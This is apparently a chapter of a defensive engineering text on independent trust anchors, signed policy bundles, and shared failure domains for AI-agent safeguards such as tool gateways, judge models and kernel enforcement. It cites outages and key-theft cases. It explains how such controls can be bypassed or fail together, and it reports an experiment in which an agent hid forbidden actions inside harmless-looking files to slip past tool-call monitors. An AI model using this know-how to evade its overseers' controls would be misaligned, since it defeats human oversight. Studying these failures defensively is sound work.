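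Some keys have to be online because a program uses them many times a day. The Update Framework (TUF) gives those keys the least authority. Its specification says root keys should be offline, on machines with no network connection, and forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install.

Signatures also expire. A timestamp might last a day or two and a root file several years, so a stolen timestamp key quickly loses its value unless the thief can keep using it. Samuel and colleagues call this implicit revocation, because trust ends without anyone sending a message. In explicit revocation, root signs a new list without the stolen key. Expiry adds a dependency on the client's clock, which the client uses to check the date. If an attacker can set back the clocks of several safeguards through one time server, all of them may accept expired files.

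To replace the root keys, the company issues a new root file signed by a threshold of the old keys and a threshold of the new ones, with a version number exactly one higher than the last. A client that has been switched off for a year downloads each intermediate version in turn and checks it against the keys it already trusts. This works as long as attackers have stolen fewer than a threshold of the old keys. If they have stolen more, the company has to replace the anchor some other way. The specification advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

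TUF's roles are less independent in practice than they appear in the table. Many projects sign the timestamp and snapshot files automatically, often on one server, so a single break-in can give an attacker control of both roles. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role may then carry essentially all the responsibility for what clients install. They also assume that the publisher's internal procedures are sound, so TUF will still deliver a bad rule if the authorised signers approve it.

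*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) describes a partial defense against stolen developer keys. Independent parties jointly check that an update follows the publisher's release policy and that the program matches its source code. A thief with the developers' keys would still have to get a malicious update past those checks.

### The threshold sum

A threshold helps only as much as the storage of the keys allows. Suppose that three keys can sign policy bundles, any two signatures are enough, and each key has an independent 0.01 chance of being stolen in a year. A thief needs exactly two of them or all three:

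P(forgery) = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 34 times lower than the risk with one key. Now suppose that one key service holds all three keys, and has a 0.005 chance of being compromised. The attacker can succeed through the service, or can steal two keys separately if the service holds up:

P(forgery) = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0053

The service accounts for about 94% of the total. The threshold has reduced the risk by a little less than half compared with a single key, when it should have reduced it 34 times. Other arrangements show what would help:

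| Arrangement | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|
| One key | 0.0100 |
| Any two of three keys, all stored separately | 0.0003 |
| Any two of three keys, two of them on the same laptop | 0.0100 |
| Any two of three keys, all in one service | 0.0053 |
| All three keys needed, all in one service | 0.0050 |
| Any two of three keys, each in its own service | 0.0007 |

The laptop row assumes that a thief who gets into the laptop gets both keys. Requiring a third signature barely helps if the service holds that key too, and it means that losing any one key would stop all new policy. Separate services cut the risk about eightfold even though each is as likely to fail as the shared one.

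Samuel and colleagues warn that the chance of a key's compromise is hard to determine, so the figures are imprecise. The comparison between them is more reliable. The custody service's risk is added to the total in full, while the risks of separate thefts are multiplied together, so the service accounts for most of the total risk unless it is far safer than the individual keys. A service that only one trusted administrator can operate has the same problem.

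### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose root certificate shipped with the major browsers. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one that worked for Google's sites. Fox-IT, a security company, investigated the break-in and published its findings in *Operation Black Tulip* (2011) and a longer report the following year. According to records of certificate checks, about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, encountered the false Google certificate. Someone there was probably intercepting people's email.

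DigiNotar ran its certificate authorities on eight servers, and an intruder gained control of all of them. The servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of machines under common administration, and Fox-IT found that one username and password gave access to all eight.

DigiNotar's recovery failed because the break-in that let the intruder issue false certificates also compromised the records needed to revoke them. In July the company revoked the false certificates it found, but certificates are usually revoked by serial number, and it had no reliable record of everything the intruder had issued. The servers stored their logs locally, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Browser makers eventually removed DigiNotar's root altogether, which also invalidated its legitimate certificates.

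The false Google certificate came to light in late August because of a separate trust anchor. Google's Chrome browser had a short built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. DigiNotar was not on it, so a user in Iran saw a warning even though the certificate's chain was valid. Google owned the list and controlled its distribution, so the intruder at DigiNotar couldn't change it.

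### The Microsoft key stolen by Storm-0558

In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft named and links to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, described the case in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

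Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and used different keys for business accounts. This separation could protect the government mailboxes only if the email system enforced it, which it didn't do. Microsoft had begun publishing both kinds of key through a common service, and the email system's developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of account a key was valid for. The system therefore accepted business tokens signed with the consumer key.

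Expiry would have stopped this key. Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it suspended the procedure after it contributed to a major outage. The company had no other way of replacing the keys and no alarm for old ones still in use, so a seven-year-old key could still open mailboxes in 2023. Microsoft first suggested that the thieves had found the key in a crash report, but later said it had found no crash report containing the key. The board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how the key was stolen, which is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate of the chance of key theft.

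The State Department discovered the intrusion because its analysts had written a rule that raised an alarm when an unusual application read mail. The rule relied on detailed logs that came only with a more expensive licence. The forged tokens passed the login check, but the alarm didn't depend on whether a token was valid.

### Attestation and the chip maker's root

Hardware attestation can strengthen these arrangements. A key inside a processor or security chip signs a report of which software the machine is running, and a chain of certificates links that key to the chip maker's root. A key service could then release the bundle-signing key only to machines running approved software. A judge model's provider could similarly prove which program handles the customer's data.

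Safeguards that depend on such reports may share the chip maker's root even when they have separate keys, machines and administrators. In October 2025 academic researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that recovered attestation keys from server processors after physical tampering. The chip makers do not promise protection against this kind of physical attack.

An attacker can forge attestation reports without access to the victim's machines by buying a suitable server, extracting its key at leisure, and signing reports that describe approved software on a genuine chip. Any safeguard that accepts every genuine chip of that make may accept those reports. An operator can limit the damage by accepting reports only from its own individually registered machines, and by never releasing an important key based on attestation alone. Using a second chip maker adds a separate root of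 trust, but the same attack may work on both makers' chips, since TEE.fail worked on machines from more than one maker.

### Different keys that share an algorithm

Two anchors can have different keys, owners and buildings and still fail together if both use an algorithm that someone has learned to break. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

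The statement adds that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". If a system used the affected algorithms for several safeguards, those safeguards therefore shared a failure domain from the day the system was built, but an inventory of keys and custodians would not have shown it. Both companies brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier.

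Outside experts have tried to infer which algorithms are affected. The NSA had issued an advisory three days earlier, asking operators to look for a list of algorithms in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) noticed that the list covered 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, the two families of mathematics behind most signatures in use. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the NSA's older guidance already preferred the same alternatives and the new list might only repeat it.

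The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common 256-bit curve, from March 15, 2027. Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026) notes that Chrome will still accept authorities with 2048-bit RSA keys, which experts had rated weaker than P-256. That favours Valsorda's reading, though Google named no flaw. But the head of Cloudflare, a large internet company that had received a private briefing, told people to assume that RSA is affected too, in a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

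By Hurst's count, about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority with a P-256 key. Those authorities include separate organisations with separate keys, so they are independent on most measures, but they are a single failure domain if the algorithm they share is broken.

Samuel and colleagues foresaw this in 2010 and advised publishers to vary their key types and the software that generates the keys. But different key types can share a weakness. The reference version of The Update Framework defines three signature schemes: RSA, Ed25519 and P-256. Suppose a company has one key of each type and requires signatures from any two. Ed25519 and P-256 both use 256-bit elliptic curves, so if Valsorda is right, one mathematical advance could let an attacker forge both signatures and meet the threshold. The company would need a threshold that keys from a single family of algorithms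 can't meet.

Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable anchor is left, because an attacker can choose which one to forge. Adding a stronger anchor therefore doesn't help until the operator finds and removes every old one, including any that safeguards keep for emergencies.

Removal is hardest for keys in hardware. Garrett writes that most TPMs (the security chips that hold a computer's identity keys) more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. RSA signing on these chips is slow. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars, so a P-256 key in a chip could still be safer than a stronger key on a disk if breaking P-256 costs more than that. Nobody outside a small group knows whether it does. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness now depends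 on "agility, not faith in any single algorithm". For a safeguard, agility means that the operator can change the algorithm without replacing the machine or switching off the check.

### Hybrid signatures

A hybrid signature combines two signatures on the same message, each made with a different algorithm. If the program that checks them requires both to be valid, a forger has to break both algorithms. Valsorda recommends that OpenSSH users move to a key type that pairs Ed25519 with ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. If either algorithm turns out to be flawed, the other still protects the login.

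The protection disappears if the program accepts either signature on its own. Operators may be tempted to allow this during a migration so that older machines keep working, but an attacker then needs to forge only the easier signature. Forgery becomes more likely than with either algorithm alone because, as in a chain of keys, breaking any one is enough.

Relying entirely on a new algorithm is risky. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. The attack doesn't imply that ML-DSA is weak, and Valsorda reads the NSA's advice as showing no new concern about ML-DSA. But the whole industry is about to depend on a few algorithms. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple,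 Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, urges organisations to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible. They should do so, even though the new algorithms will become shared components too.

A root key signs so rarely that it can use a more cautious signature scheme than most keys. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, the tools used to produce file fingerprints. Its signatures are much larger than those of ML-DSA, which is a nuisance for a busy server but hardly matters for a file that changes once a year. Requiring signatures from both schemes would protect a root against a flaw in either one, but not against theft if both private keys were in the same safe.

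### A test for independent anchors

Two safeguards have independent trust anchors only if the anchors differ in all six respects below, because a match in any one gives both safeguards a common cause of failure.

| What must differ | How two anchors can fail the test |
|---|---|
| Key | Both safeguards accept the same key, or accept each other's keys, as Microsoft's email system did |
| Custodian | One person or supplier can sign with both keys |
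| Storage | One key service, server or backup holds both private keys |
| Installation path | One disk image or deployment tool installs both public keys |
| Recovery path | The replacement for one key needs a signature from the other, or both depend on the same records |
| Algorithm | One mathematical advance could break both, even if their names differ |

Suppose the company in the server-maintenance example gives the program check and the gateway separate bundle-signing keys, held by different teams in different services. The two trust anchors then have independent keys, custodians and storage. But if the company builds the machines for both programs from one disk image, the anchors share an installation path, and someone who alters the image can replace both public keys. If both keys use P-256, the anchors also share an algorithm.

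A drill can expose a shared recovery path that may not appear in the documentation. In a test copy of the system, the company can treat the gateway's key as stolen, revoke it and install a replacement. The gateway should then reject new bundles signed with the old key, and the program check should work as before. If staff can't deliver the gateway's new key without the program check's key, the two anchors are still not independent.

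## Safeguards that read the same policy bundle

In the server-maintenance example, the program check and the gateway both read the policy bundle, so one wrong rule can cause both to allow the agent to copy the customer database to an outside address. Giving each safeguard its own signing key and machine wouldn't change that.

### The life of a policy bundle

Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is a free program that decides whether a set of rules permits a request. A gateway can send it each tool call and act on the answer. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes how new rules reach the program. Suppose the company wants its maintenance agent to send data only to approved addresses:

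1. An engineer writes the rule in Rego, OPA's policy language, and lists the approved addresses in a separate data file.
2. A build command packs both files into a compressed archive, which is the bundle. It can include a revision label.
3. A signing command computes a fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints with a private key.
4. The engineer puts the bundle on a web server, and each copy of OPA regularly asks that server for anything new.
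5. OPA checks the signature, checks that the list names the same files as the bundle contains, and compares each file with its fingerprint.
6. If every check succeeds, OPA replaces its old rules and data and applies the new ones immediately, without a restart.
7. If the company has turned on persistence, OPA also saves the bundle to disk. After a restart, it can load that copy if the server is unreachable.

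If a check fails, OPA keeps its existing bundle and reports the failure in its error log and through a status service. This is sensible because an attacker can't remove the rules just by corrupting a download. But staff who don't read the reports may think a new prohibition is in force when it isn't.

OPA's configuration file holds the key for checking signatures in its "keys" section, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*, so anyone who can edit that file can replace the key. If a bundle's entry in the file doesn't name a key, OPA activates an unsigned bundle without any check. OPA also supports signatures that use one secret for both signing and checking. With these, anyone who can read one gateway's configuration can sign bundles for every gateway that has the same secret.

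In the sample configuration, one server distributes the bundles and receives the status reports and decision logs. An attacker who controls such a server could withhold a new rule and discard the reports that would show which rules are in force.

Companies with many copies of OPA can distribute their configuration in a "discovery bundle". Open Policy Agent's *Discovery* recommends signing this bundle because it carries the keys that verify all the other bundles, but OPA doesn't enforce this. If the discovery bundle is unsigned, an attacker who replaces it can supply a new key, and bundles signed with that key will pass every later check. The key that verifies the discovery bundle can come only from the configuration file on the machine, so a discovery bundle can't replace that key.

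OPA can also receive small updates as "delta bundles", which change the data without resending everything, but delta bundles don't support signing. In the example, the approved addresses are data, so an attacker could add one without touching the rule. A delta bundle with an empty list of changes deletes all the data. A rule that permits only listed addresses would then safely permit none, but a rule that blocks only listed addresses would stop working.

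### Which faults a signature catches

| Fault | Example | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule, correctly signed | An engineer approves an address that belongs to an outsider | No |
| Tampered bundle | An intruder on the web server edits the address list | Yes, if OPA has the right key and the intruder can't sign |
| Stale bundle | The server keeps offering last month's bundle | No |

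Signing protects the bundle only against changes made after it is signed. If an intruder changes the rule on the engineer's machine before then, the bad rule gets a valid signature. The default signing code in Open Policy Agent (OPA) uses a private key accessible on the local machine, so one break-in there may expose both the rules and the key. OPA currently accepts only one signature per bundle, so the company can't use the threshold schemes described earlier unless it writes its own verification code.

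OPA accepts a stale bundle because it ignores the signing time. The signature file can include this time, but the documentation describes it as informational. An attacker who controls the server can therefore keep OPA on an old bundle. The Update Framework limits this attack with expiry dates. A network fault can also keep OPA on an old bundle, and a restart can restore a withdrawn permission if OPA loads an old persisted copy.

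The company could add an expiry date to the bundle's data and a rule that refuses every request after that date. This limits how long an old permission can last, but a long server outage would also stop the agent's legitimate work. Comparing the revision labels on all the gateways is less disruptive, but it only works if the labels reach someone by a route the bundle server doesn't control.

### Common errors in rules

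Some errors come from rules that many organisations copy. Aqua Security's *OPA Gatekeeper Bypass Reveals Risks in Kubernetes Policy Engines* examined a ready-made rule for Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run containers across groups of machines. The rule is supposed to allow container images (the packages from which containers start) only from approved sources. It checks whether an image's address begins with an entry on a list of approved addresses. If an approved entry lacks a closing slash, an attacker can register a longer address that starts with the same characters, and the rule accepts it.

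Aqua's researchers found many configurations with this error. They also found a similar weakness in a policy for Kyverno, a different policy engine, so writing the rule in another language had not prevented the mistake. Google Cloud's *Constraint template library* includes a rule of the same kind. Two teams with no contact can therefore sign separate bundles that have the same hole, because both copied a popular template and filled it in the same way. The replacement in Open Policy Agent's *Allowed Images* requires an exact match unless the author specifies a looser one.

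Translating a plain-language instruction into a precise rule can also introduce errors. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate 607 instructions from software projects into rules for their enforcement system. Every rule compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. This shows that the system can read the rules, but not that they match the original instructions.

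In a separate experiment, another AI agent translated 38 instructions into such rules, and the researchers applied them to 114 recorded tasks that contained a violation and 76 that did not. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Some rules were too narrow and missed violations, while others were too broad and caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions. After the translating agent received the missed cases and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is inflated because the retest used the same cases, but the improvement shows how much a team can learn by testing rules against examples of what they should stop.

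A correct rule can also be set to the wrong mode. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a setting for its agent policies that records a decision without enforcing it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a similar setting in OpenShell, a sandbox for agents. When OpenShell inspects individual web requests, by default it logs violations and forwards the requests anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to find mistakes and then switching to enforcement. If nobody makes the switch, OpenShell will keep logging violations without stopping them.

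### Cedar at the gateway and in the kernel

Some suppliers write a policy once and apply it in two places. Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* (Peter Kelly, June 2026) describes such a design. The rules are written in Cedar, a policy language that refuses any request no rule permits and lets a "forbid" rule override every "permit" rule. The gateway applies these rules to tool calls. Tigera also translates some of them into eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel and can block file access or network connections.

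The two enforcement points have different information. A gateway has data on which agent is calling, which tool it is requesting and how many other agents have passed the task along, but not on what a program does on the agent's machine after it starts. The kernel handles every file the program opens and every connection it makes, but has no record of why the program does so.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows why the second point is useful. Three systems that examined tool calls detected only 34% to 40% of the violations, about half the rate that ActPlane achieved in the kernel. They caught almost none when the agent hid the forbidden action inside a file that seemed to have a harmless purpose, because the tool call that ran the file looked harmless too. The kernel still had to carry out the forbidden action.

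Even with two enforcement points, some rules are enforced at only one. Kelly notes that only the rules relevant to the kernel compile for it, and the rest stay at the gateway. Only the gateway, therefore, can enforce a limit on how many times agents may delegate a task. Both could enforce a limit on network destinations, and the next table shows what happens to a rule of that kind.

| What goes wrong | Gateway | Kernel |
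|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a connection that avoids the gateway | Fails | Works |
| An attacker takes over the kernel on the agent's machine | Works | Fails |
| The translation into eBPF is wrong | Works | Fails |
| The Cedar rule is wrong | Fails | Fails |

The second row assumes that the network still forces the agent's traffic through the gateway.

Tigera argues that the kernel's baseline limits the damage from a misconfigured gateway policy. That is true if the baseline contains a different rule that also covers the action. If the kernel's rule was translated from the mistaken gateway rule, it contains the same mistake. StrongDM sells a similar design in which the gateway, a relay and the kernel all enforce one set of Cedar policies. All three also send their records through the same audit system.

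In a smaller experiment, *Secure Agents* loaded the same six-clause Cedar policy into two agent frameworks and tried six cases in each. Both frameworks gave identical verdicts, which is what a company wants when it checks for consistency, but a mistaken clause would also have produced identical verdicts.

### One source or separate sources

The case for a single policy source is fairly strong. Reviewers have one text to read, and nobody has to work out which of two conflicting rules the company meant. Kelly predicts that two policy stores, with separate teams and reviews, will inevitably diverge. If both enforcement points must approve an action, it is refused whenever they disagree, so drift first shows up as blocked work. The danger is that someone in a hurry then loosens the stricter rule to get the work moving again.

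A single source also suits mathematical checking. AWS designed Cedar so that automated reasoning tools can analyse it. An engineer might use such a tool to check whether any combination of rules lets the maintenance agent read the customer database. The answer covers every possible request, but the tool checks only the questions the engineer thinks to ask.

Other proofs concern the translation of a written policy into the rules a system enforces. *ClawLess* (2026) describes a large gap between a high-level security policy and the system calls through which a program requests kernel operations, and it uses a compiler to translate between them. People who write both versions by hand may translate the policy incorrectly. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents a compiler with a proof that the monitors it generates match the written policy. The proof would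 still hold if the policy permitted the wrong thing.

Some invented numbers help to compare the two approaches. Suppose an attacker has a 0.05 chance of getting around each enforcement point in a year, independently, and a shared rule has a 0.02 chance of being wrong. Then

P(both fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² ≈ 0.022

Suppose separate teams write the two rules, with less time to review each one, so each rule has a 0.04 chance of being wrong. The chance that each enforcement point fails is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 0.088. If the teams' errors are independent, the chance that both points fail is 0.088², or about 0.008. Separate rules cut the risk by almost two thirds, even though each is twice as likely to be wrong as the shared rule.

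That advantage depends on the teams making different mistakes. With these numbers, it disappears if the second rule is wrong in about 45% of the cases where the first is wrong. Aqua's findings make that kind of overlap plausible for rules that start from common templates. The calculation also leaves out the harm from refusing legitimate actions, which will usually be greater with two sets of rules.

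### A small set of fixed prohibitions

A company can keep most rules in one main bundle and have different people write a few fixed prohibitions in another form. The company stores and signs these prohibitions separately. An action has to pass both sets of rules, so nothing in the main bundle can override a prohibition.

A Cedar "forbid" rule in the main bundle would override a mistaken "permit" rule, but it isn't an independent safeguard, because anyone who can edit the bundle can delete it.

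Kubernetes recently added a way to keep such prohibitions separate. Its API server can apply policies to requests to change the system before accepting them. Administrators normally create these policies through the same server, so an administrator with enough privileges can also delete them. Since version 1.36, the server can instead load policies from files on its disk before it accepts any requests (Kubernetes, 2026). Nobody can remove these policies through the API. The feature reached beta in version 1.37 in August (Kubernetes, 2026).

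One intended use in Kubernetes' *KEP-5793* is a baseline that holds even if someone deletes or misconfigures the main policy engine. The sample rule prohibits privileged containers, which have almost the same access to the host machine as a program running directly on it. An agent that could start such a container might reach the safeguards outside its own.

In the main bundle, the company could write this prohibition in Rego:

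```rego
deny contains "No privileged containers" if {
    not input.request.namespace in data.exempt_namespaces
    some c in input.request.object.spec.containers
    c.securityContext.privileged == true
}
```

A namespace is a named division of a Kubernetes system. The rule refuses a request if its namespace is not on an exempt list and any of its containers is privileged. The fixed version, in a file on the API server's disk, could use CEL, the expression language for Kubernetes policies:

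```
object.spec.containers.all(c,
    !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false))
```

This expression accepts a request only if none of the listed containers is privileged. If an engineer adds the agent's namespace to the exempt list by mistake, the Rego rule no longer applies to the agent, but the CEL rule still does because it doesn't use that list. These disk-based policies can't refer to objects in the Kubernetes API, so a change to the main policy's data can't affect them. If Kubernetes' own system components need privileged containers, a setting in the same disk file can exempt their namespace.

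The two versions still share an error. Both check only the main list of containers, but Kubernetes has separate lists for containers that run during start-up and for temporary ones added for debugging. The short sample in the KEP-5793 proposal has the same gap, whereas the longer sample in the Kubernetes 1.36 announcement checks all three lists. A second author is more likely to notice such a gap if they work from a plain-language statement of the prohibition instead of the first author's code. For the same reason, a company that uses AI to write rules shouldn't have one model write both versions.

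The versions also share the API server, so neither helps if an attacker takes it over or starts a container without going through it. A prohibition at a separate enforcement point would still apply in either case.

How the disk files are delivered matters as much as what they say. Kubernetes checks that the files are valid but doesn't check their signatures, so the company's deployment tool would have to do that before installing them. If the same tool and account also install the main bundle, one compromise can change both. One of the delivery methods Kubernetes suggests is a ConfigMap, but people can edit ConfigMaps through a Kubernetes API, so using one may restore some of the access that the disk files were meant to remove.

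Each API server loads its own files, and Kubernetes doesn't synchronise them. Kubernetes publishes a fingerprint of each server's loaded configuration so operators can find a server with different rules. A server won't start if a file is invalid. If someone installs an invalid file later, the server keeps using the last valid version, much as OPA does.

NVIDIA's OpenShell enforces both a customer's policy file and fixed prohibitions in its own code. The policy file sets limits on files, processes and network access, and OPA evaluates the network rules. OpenShell locks the file and process sections when the sandbox starts but allows changes to the network section while it runs. Locking a section also preserves any mistakes already in it. No policy can relax the fixed prohibitions. For example, OpenShell always blocks the address range containing the services that give cloud machines information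 about themselves, sometimes including credentials. The people who write the customer's policy don't write these prohibitions, but both sets of rules run in OpenShell, so a flaw there could affect both.

In ActPlane, the operator loads the most important rules before the agent starts. The agent can later add restrictions but can't remove or weaken those rules. The kernel also rejects any added rule that would create the conditions for an exception to an earlier prohibition, because otherwise the agent could make the prohibition useless without changing it.

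Few rules are suitable to be kept outside the main bundle. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 software projects and found 1,127 policies that a system could check from files, commands or network activity. Only 26.4% of these policies stated everything needed to enforce them. Most of the others depended on details of the project, such as which command runs its tests, and the rest depended on the current task. Project details and tasks change, and rules that need frequent editing belong in the main bundle.

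Operators also need a way to correct a fixed prohibition that turns out to be wrong. In Kubernetes, an operator edits the file on disk, and the server picks up the change without a restart. The edit doesn't go through the API, so a bad prohibition can't block it.

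## Configuration and infrastructure that fail everywhere at once

Two safeguards with separate rules, keys and machines can still fail at the same time if they share an electricity supply, get their settings from the same service or run the same software package. Companies that run large cloud systems were dealing with this problem long before anyone ran AI agents, and some publish detailed accounts of their failures.

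### Hosts, racks, zones and regions

Cloud engineers group their equipment into nested failure domains. A *host* is one physical machine. A *rack* is a cabinet of hosts that usually share a network switch and a power feed. A *zone* is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network, and a *region* is a group of zones in the same part of the world. Two copies of a tool gateway on one host both stop if the host crashes. Copies in separate zones should survive a power cut at one data centre, and copies in separate regions should survive a flood that closes every data centre in a city.

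These boundaries protect only against the faults that engineers planned for. In October 2026 one zone of Google's London region lost power (Google Cloud, 2026). The site had two power feeds, batteries that lasted about five minutes and a bank of diesel generators. One feed was disconnected for repairs when a cable fault cut the other. Either of two controllers could start the generators if the other broke, but both ran the same program and read the same sensors. The sensors measured voltage upstream of the disconnected switch, where it was still normal, so neither controller sent the start signal and the batteries ran out.

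The outage then spread beyond the zone. Work moved from the failed zone to the other two and filled their spare capacity, while some services in the healthy zones stalled while waiting for replies from components in the failed one. The disruption lasted just over six hours. An operator who keeps a standby gateway in another zone should have it already running, because many other customers will want new machines there at the same time.

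### The control plane and the data plane

The *control plane* is the part of a system that changes it, for example by creating machines or distributing settings. The *data plane* does the everyday work with the settings it already has. In a tool gateway, the data plane allows or refuses calls, and the control plane delivers new policy bundles.

The control plane can also carry one mistake to every copy. Suppose a company runs gateways in three zones, and each zone is out of service 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. All three would be out together for about 0.03 seconds a year. If, once a year, the control plane sends all three a setting that crashes them for an hour, that is more than 100,000 times as much downtime. Adding a fourth zone wouldn't reduce it, because all the gateways are in one failure domain for faults in their settings.

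### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the Windows kernel, where it can block malicious programs. The company sends new detection patterns as data files, so it can respond to new attacks without changing the program. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Machines were at risk if they were online during a 78-minute period and received the file. The users included airlines, banks and hospitals.

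CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that was defined with 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern of that type accepted any value for the 21st input. The July file contained a pattern that required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist. Because the program was running in the kernel, the error crashed the whole machine.

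CrowdStrike had several layers of testing, and all of them missed the error. The automated tests accepted any value for the 21st input, as the earlier patterns had. The validator that approved each file relied on the definition that listed 21 inputs, so it found nothing wrong. Microsoft's certification programme tested each version of the software, but only with the data files that existed at the time.

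The missing safeguard was a staged release, which would have sent the file to a small group of machines first. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases, with a waiting period between groups, and lets customers choose when and where they receive these files. It also made the program check how many inputs it has before reading them.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. It resembles the centralised policy decision point that the six cyber agencies recommend for AI agents. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes how Service Control failed in every region at once.

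On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet. On June 12 someone added one with some fields left blank by mistake, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

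The data plane did better. Existing resources largely kept working, BTW Media reports, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or expanding them.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off switch for the new check, and it took effect everywhere within 40 minutes. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also disabled its status service. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud too.

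Google promised to copy such data around the world gradually, leaving time to detect errors, even where the business wants it everywhere at once, and to put new code behind switches that are off by default. But in February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models. Customers of its Vertex AI service saw more errors than usual for almost two hours, and Google promised mandatory validation checkpoints for future changes.

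That second outage could have made an agent and its judge model unavailable together. A company might run the agent on one Gemini model and the judge on an older one, expecting some independence between them, but both models were behind the same filter.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and can score each request to estimate whether it comes from a person or a bot. The scoring system reads a file listing the traits it uses. Every five minutes, Cloudflare rebuilt this file and sent it to its whole network. On November 18, a change to database permissions made the query behind the file return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the program's limit of 200, and the program crashed.

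Cloudflare was applying the permissions change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours by stopping new files and manually distributing an old one.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, and they failed differently. The newer version returned errors, while the older one kept working but gave every request a score of zero, which meant "bot", so websites that blocked bots turned away real visitors. If a judge model used a risk score where zero meant "safe", the same fault would make it approve everything without raising an error.

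By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished a large programme of repairs prompted by this outage and another in December 2025. It now sends out most internal configuration changes in stages, monitors each stage and reverses bad changes automatically. It also built emergency access routes for 18 key services, because its engineers had relied on Cloudflare's own products to reach the systems they needed to fix. More than 200 staff practised using these routes in April. The company had another outage in February, while the work was still under way. In its post about that outage, Cloudflare (2026) calls some manual steps in managing customers' internet addresses risky.

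### Software packages that many agents share

A software package can spread a fault almost as fast as a configuration service can. LiteLLM, a free package that some agent frameworks install automatically, gives programs one interface to many companies' AI models and can also run as a gateway.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that code in the gateway's server file searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to an outside address. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads and estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was latest.

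LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and the usual rate for all versions combined is about 1,700.

The attackers got in through another safeguard, a security scanner called Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. A compromised version ran in the same environment as the rest of the build, where it had access to the passwords for publishing new releases. LiteLLM then set out to separate the stages of its build and replace those passwords with short-lived credentials.

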